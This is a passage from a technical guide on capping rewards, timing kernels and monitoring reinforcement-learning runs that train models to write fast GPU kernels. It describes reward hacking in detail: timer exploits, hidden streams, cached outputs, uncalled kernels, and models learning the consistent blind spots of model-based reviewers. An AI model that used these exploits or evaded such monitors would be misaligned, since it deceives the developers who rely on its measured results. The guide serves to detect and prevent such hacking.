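- Good options must be common enough. A quantilizer can't choose a kernel that the base model never writes.
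- The bound applies to a single choice. If a developer quantilizes each of three rounds of revision separately, the limit on the increase is 1/q³, or 1,000 for q = 10%.

Training with a capped reward is closely related to quantilization. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy scales the probabilities of equally rewarded programs by the same factor, so programs that reach the cap keep their original proportions to one another. As the penalty weakens, the policy moves towards writing only these programs. In the limit it becomes a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of the original policy's programs that reached the cap.

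This shows why a higher cap carries more risk. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the original policy's programs is an exploit that measures above any of these caps, and that honest kernels get rarer as they get faster:

| Cap | Honest kernels at or above the cap, per 10,000 | Share of exploits in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| 2× | 500 | 0.2% |
| 3× | 100 | 1% |
| 4× | 10 | 9% |

The original policy rarely writes kernels that reach a 4× speedup, so raising the cap from 3× to 4× makes the same single exploit a much larger share of those that do.

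That guarantee doesn't hold in real training. Some runs, including Kevin's, have no KL penalty, and GRPO's division changes what the algorithm maximizes. A policy can also settle on a single program, which may be the exploit. The quantilizer is more useful for choosing where to put the cap than for predicting what the policy will do.

### Setting the cap

The hardware limit alone is a poor choice for the cap. With a cap at 10.5×, the average tighter bound for KernelBench's short chains, an exploit could earn three and a half times as much for speed as an honest 3× kernel. A developer can combine the bound with evidence of what real kernels have achieved:

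1. Time the reference in plain PyTorch and with torch.compile, and use the faster one as the baseline. In the running example, this is the compiled version at 0.40 ms.
2. Calculate the shortest possible time from the inputs the task needs and the outputs it must produce, and allow for the time it takes to launch a kernel. If the result is 0.25 ms, the ceiling is 1.6×.
3. Find the fastest kernel that has passed a careful inspection. It can come from an expert or from a search with a stronger model. Suppose it takes 0.32 ms, a speedup of 1.25×. If it beats the calculated bound, find out whether the bound or the kernel is wrong before training.
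4. Set the cap slightly above this speedup, but never above the ceiling. A margin of 10% gives a cap of about 1.38×, or 0.29 ms.
5. Scale the speed term so that every task offers the same maximum reward.

For the last step, the developer can divide the logarithm of the speedup by the logarithm of the cap:

speed term = log(speedup) ÷ log(cap), kept between 0 and 1

If a correct kernel also earns 1 point, the example gives these rewards:

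| Program | Measured time | Speedup over the baseline | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches torch.compile | 0.40 ms | 1× | 1.00 |
| Modest improvement | 0.36 ms | 1.11× | 1.33 |
| Fastest inspected kernel | 0.32 ms | 1.25× | 1.70 |
| Kernel at the hardware limit | 0.25 ms | 1.6× | 2.00 |
| Exploit | 0.01 ms | 40× | 2.00 |

The scaling addresses the bias toward easy kernels that CUDA Agent describes, since a task with a cap of 1.38× now has the same maximum reward as one with a cap of 10×. It matters most for PPO and for versions of GRPO that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. In versions that do, the scaling makes no difference in a group where every kernel is correct and none has reached either end of the scale.

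Scaling amplifies timing errors on tasks with almost no room for improvement. If the cap is 1.05×, a timing error of 1% changes the speed term by about 0.2. For such tasks, the developer should reward only correctness.

The developer also has to choose the reward for a failed program. If it is 0, an exploit would have to work more than 67% of the time to beat the modest improvement in the table, and if it is −1, more than 78% of the time. A harsher penalty also discourages ambitious honest rewrites, which often fail at first, so it suits a policy that already writes mostly correct kernels.

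A small trial run can show whether the cap is set sensibly. If none of the inspected kernels come near it, as with AMDKernelVault, its exact value hardly matters yet. If many kernels reach it, the developer can check that they are legitimate and then raise the cap for the next run.

A cap is less suitable when the aim is a single record-breaking kernel, as in the competition task where a model trained on an uncapped reward beat the best human entry. In such a search, the developer can inspect each new record by hand, and a cap would stop rewarding progress while faster kernels are still wanted.

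## Monitoring a training run and deciding when to stop

A cap limits the reward a model can get from an exploit, but the reward curve still can't show whether the kernels are really getting faster. A developer has to check that during the run, starting with the timings, because every later check depends on them.

### Timing a kernel reliably

While training CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues found that repeated timings of the same kernel varied a lot, which made the reward noisy. They settled on this procedure:

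1. Give each evaluation its own GPU. Timings on a shared GPU varied much more, even when the GPU looked mostly idle.
2. Run the reference and the new kernel in pairs, in random order, because later runs benefit from a warm cache.
3. Repeat for 30 minutes, which gives between tens of thousands and a million rounds.
4. Split the measured speedups into seven batches and average each one. Discard the evaluation if the variance between the seven averages is above 0.005.
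5. Take the median of the seven averages as the speedup.
6. If the speedup is above 3×, or more than twice the previous best, repeat the measurement on another GPU of the same type. Accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

The variance limit in step 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07. That is 7% of a 1× speedup but only 0.7% of a 10× speedup, so the limit is stricter for kernels with larger speedups. For a kernel near 1× that is barely within the limit, the median could easily be off by 3%. A limit on the relative spread would be equally strict for all kernels.

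Repeating the measurement on a second GPU catches temporary glitches but not exploits, because a program that hides its work in an extra stream gets the same false speedup on every GPU.

At 30 minutes per program, timing a group of 16 takes eight GPU-hours. *CUDA Agent* used a separate pool of 128 GPUs for testing and timing. A developer with fewer GPUs can time every program briefly and run the 30-minute procedure only on the fastest ones. Liu and colleagues ran each evaluation in a fresh process so that a crashing kernel couldn't disturb the next measurement.

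### Why the fastest of many timings is too fast

Suppose 16 programs are equally fast, and each measured speedup has a random error of 5%. The program with the highest measurement will look about 9% faster than it is, simply because it had the luckiest error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected size of this effect is the noise multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of programs:

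| Equally fast programs | Apparent gain of the best, 5% noise | Apparent gain of the best, 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 9% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 12% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 3.2% |

A graph of the best speedup so far will rise during training even if the policy learns nothing, because more noisy timings give more chances for an unusually fast one. Timing the fastest solution again and keeping only the new measurement corrects this, since the new measurement had no part in the selection. Averaging 25 independent timings also cuts 5% noise to 1%, but it can't remove an error that all 25 share, such as a warm cache.

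The threshold for counting a speedup as real has to depend on how noisy the timings are. *MusaCoder* counts a kernel as faster only above 1.1×, to filter out measurement noise. With a single timing and 5% noise, a kernel that only matches the baseline would pass that threshold 2.3% of the time, and the best of eight such kernels would pass it 17% of the time. A threshold of 1.01×, which Li and colleagues used for CUDA-L1's final results, needs very precise timing, because at 5% noise one such kernel would pass it 42% of the time.

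### Checking that the program did the work

Dr. Kernel's harness failed any program that launched no Triton kernel, because the speed of a program that skipped the task is meaningless. Without that check, Fast@1 stalled after about 50 steps. A developer could easily miss such a stall, because the training reward then counts uncalled kernels as successes and may keep rising. Developers can detect it by testing each checkpoint more strictly than the reward does, as Liu and colleagues did.

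One trivial kernel is enough to satisfy the check, so the lazy kernel that accounted for 0.014% of GPU time would pass. Logging the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels helps catch such cases.

*CUDA Agent* prevents some exploits before training starts. It protects the test scripts and gives the model no web search, so the model can't look up solutions online. It also filters the training tasks down to 6,000, removing those with random outputs, those with constant outputs (like the one CUDA-L1 solved by returning zeros), and those whose reference implementation takes less than 1 ms or more than 100 ms.

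*CUDA Agent* tests each program on five random inputs, compared with 1,000 for CUDA-L1. If a program gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs, five inputs will expose it about 5% of the time, and 1,000 almost always will. But extra inputs don't help if they all lack the feature that would expose the error, such as negative numbers in a ReLU test. *MusaCoder* therefore generates tests with mixed signs, extreme values, awkward sizes and unusual memory layouts.

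*MusaCoder* measures a program's speed after checking that it compiles, gives the right output and avoids forbidden PyTorch operations. The reward for using a forbidden operation is zero in the paper's text but −1 in its formula. A program that passes only some of its tests earns between −0.5 and 0, so with a reward of zero, a program caught using a forbidden operation would score higher than one that avoids them but fails some tests.

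*MusaCoder* also treats an anomalously large speedup as a failure. This removes the incentive for the crudest timing exploits, but it can also penalize a real discovery, such as CUDA-L1's solution to the diagonal-matrix task, which was 64× faster. A safer rule is to leave a suspicious program out of the update until somebody has inspected it.

### What a model-based reviewer misses

Some exploits are easier to recognize in the code than in its output. Whenever CUDA-L1's reward jumped, Li and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, check the new program for exploits. They also gave DeepSeek-R1 the three most similar examples from a database of known exploits. DeepSeek-R1 caught more than 60% of exploits.

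The effect of the 40% of exploits the reviewer misses depends on whether its mistakes are random. Suppose an honest kernel gets a reward of 2, an undetected exploit gets 100, and a detected exploit gets nothing. If the mistakes are random, so that every exploit has a 40% chance of escaping detection, trying one yields 40 on average, far more than the honest kernel. If rewards are capped at 3, the average falls to 1.2, which is less than the honest kernel's 2.

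If the reviewer recognizes some kinds of exploit every time and others never, it may still catch 60% of exploits at first, but the kinds it can't recognize always earn the full reward. Training then favours those kinds, and the catch rate falls as they spread. Even capping the reward at 3 doesn't help, because an exploit that is never caught earns 3 and the honest kernel earns 2.

Real monitors seem to make consistent mistakes rather than random ones. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, and penalized it when a monitor detected cheating. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes and were right 70% or 90% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The real monitors had consistent blind spots, which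 the model learned to exploit, so their accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well they would work during it. The tasks didn't reward speed, but a model should learn to exploit blind spots in the same way whenever undetected cheating earns more than honest work.

Another weakness of CUDA-L1's reviewer is that it examines a program only after a jump in reward. It would probably never examine one that runs at 1× and doesn't call its kernel.

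Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StitchCUDA*, have a model score every program instead. A program flagged for serious cheating earns nothing. For other correct programs, the model's scores for engineering quality and similar criteria raise or lower the speed reward, up to an overall cap:

reward = (speedup + 0.3) × (1 + λ × review score), with the review score between −0.5 and 0.5

The review is meant to discourage cheating and trivial changes, such as replacing a single ReLU. But it also gives the policy another proxy to exploit. If λ were 1, a kernel with a 2× speedup could receive a reward from 1.15 to 3.45 depending on the review, so a policy could triple its reward without making the code faster.

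So a developer also needs an audit that never affects the reward. People or a different reviewer can inspect a random sample of the programs that passed every check. If 5% of those programs are exploits, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The sample has to be random because inspecting only the fastest programs would miss exploits that run at ordinary speeds.

### Looking at more than the average

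The quartiles show how uneven the gains behind CUDA-L1's mean speedup of 3.12× were:

| Position among the 250 tasks | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 1.17× |
| Median | 1.42× |
| 75th percentile | 2.25× |
| Maximum | 120× |

Given these figures, the fastest quarter of the kernels must account for at least 61% of the total used to calculate the mean. Some tasks really do allow much larger speedups, so such a gap doesn't prove cheating, but a developer can use it to decide which programs to inspect first.

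The mean and median speedup can move in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues ran the kernels on an H100 instead of the A100 used in training, the mean rose from 3.12× to 3.85× because a few kernels gained a lot, while the median fell from 1.42× to 1.32×.

The median also has limits as a warning sign. In CUDA-L1's early training, about a third of the programs exploited the timer. If those were the fastest third, the overall median was the speedup at roughly the 74th percentile of the honest programs. The median would have been somewhat inflated, but far below the false average of 18×. Once more than half of the programs are exploits, the median is the speedup of an exploit.

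It helps to plot the mean and median speedup alongside Fast@p at several thresholds, and to keep the results for each task. If only the mean rises, a few tasks are responsible. If Fast@1 rises while Fast@1.2 stays flat, the policy is probably finding mostly small speedups, as happened in Dr. Kernel.

### Comparing each result with the hardware bound

For each kernel, the developer can divide the measured time by the shortest time the hardware allows. A ratio below 1 means that the timing, the calculated minimum or the program is wrong, and the program should get no reward until somebody finds out which. Allowing a small margin below 1 avoids false alarms, since with 5% timing noise a kernel running exactly at the minimum would measure below it half the time.

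The ratio is mainly useful for showing how much improvement may be left. A ratio above 1 doesn't rule out an exploit, because many exploits run at plausible speeds.

### When exploits become common

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes to study how long a run can go on before reward hacking sets in. They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled programs cheat. A model that cheated more at the start didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times.

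The simulator learns from a few small runs and predicts the onset for a new set-up. Its median prediction was off by 11.3%, while an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up was off by 23.5%. Since even five runs left an error that large, one clean trial run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

They also found that cheating takes over sooner with more attempts per task and when training moves from easy tasks to hard ones. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems can reduce cheating. Both findings about difficulty fit the break-even calculation for exploits, since a policy that often fails when it attempts tasks honestly has less to lose by cheating.

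Waiting to intervene in a kernel run until half of all programs contain exploits is far too late. A developer should investigate the first confirmed exploit, because training may already be reinforcing it.

### Rules for stopping

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that stops training when the score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. They simulated a mixture of training runs, some of which improved throughout while others peaked and then got worse as the model exploited its reward.

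| Stopping rule | Share of bad runs stopped | Share of healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row on a separate evaluation | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, halfway or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |

Kernel runs are harder to judge because they often level off, whereas the healthy runs in the simulation kept improving to the end. On a flat but noisy curve, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, so the rule would soon stop a run even if nothing were wrong. It would also fail to stop a run like the one without the check in Dr. Kernel, if progress stalled but never reversed.

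A developer can reduce false alarms by ignoring falls small enough to be noise. If an evaluation covers 800 independent programs and Fast@1 is about 50%, its standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point fall means little. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score also favors checkpoints that scored well by chance, so the chosen one needs a fresh evaluation.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that look for warning signs inside the models, by estimating how uncertain a learned reward model is or by checking for a rapid loss of energy in a model's final layer. A timer has no internal estimate of uncertainty, so the closest equivalent for kernels is the spread of repeated timings.

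Entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is also worth recording. A steep fall suggests that the programs are becoming too similar. A sharp rise can mean that training is breaking down. In a *CUDA Agent* run that skipped one of the preparatory training stages, entropy surged as the reward collapsed. Either problem has to be fixed in the training method, because a better harness won't help.

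The checks lead to different decisions:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Honest kernels are still getting faster, and the audit finds no exploits | Continue |
| Exploits are passing, and honest kernels are well below the ceiling | Repair the harness and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| The cap is far above any speedup that inspection has confirmed | Lower the cap |
| Honest speedups are flat, and a wider search finds nothing faster | Stop |

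### A worked example

In a hypothetical run with 200 tasks, the reward for a correct kernel is 1 plus its speedup, capped at 4×. Every 50 steps, for each task, the developer records one program that passed the training tests and runs it through stricter hidden tests.

| Step | Mean reward | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Reach 1.2× and pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.20 | 1.20× | 1.14× | 34% |
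| 100 | 2.35 | 1.35× | 1.22× | 52% |
| 150 | 2.43 | 2.47× | 1.23× | 50% |
| 200 | 2.57 | 4.17× | 1.24× | 45% |

The reward rises throughout, but the last column has fallen twice in a row. A drop of seven points could be chance with only 200 programs, so the developer pauses the run at step 200 and goes through the checks.

The developer times the 30 fastest programs again on a second GPU. All but one stay within 10% of their first measurement. The exception drops from 2.6× to 1.5×, which lowers the mean by less than 0.01. Timing noise therefore can't explain the jump in the mean.

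Every program launches its own kernel, and the model-based reviewer has approved them all, but 20 fail a hidden test that changes the input values between timed runs. These programs save their first answer and return it on later runs instead of recomputing it. The training harness didn't detect this because it timed every run on the same input.

Those 20 programs average 30×. Without them, the mean falls from 4.17× to 1.30×, slightly below its value at step 100, so the apparent progress since then came from the exploits. The median also falls, to 1.20×.

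**Hardware bound.** Of the 20 exploits, 14 have measured speeds faster than the hardware allows. The bound alone would have missed the other six, whose measured speeds are possible. The typical legitimate kernel takes 4.5 times as long as its bound, which leaves much room for improvement even if no kernel can fully reach the bound.

This is early capture, since honest kernels were improving quickly until the exploits appeared and were still far from their limits. Stopping for good would probably give up further gains. Lowering the cap to 2× wouldn't solve the problem, because most honest kernels run at about 1.2× and a working exploit would still score highest in its group.

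The developer repairs the harness and goes back to step 100. The new harness changes the input before every timed run and also checks that run's output. Before resuming, the developer samples several hundred programs from the step-100 checkpoint and tests them with the new harness, in case the exploit was already present but rare. The run then continues with the same cap, and the developer audits it every 10 steps instead of every 50.
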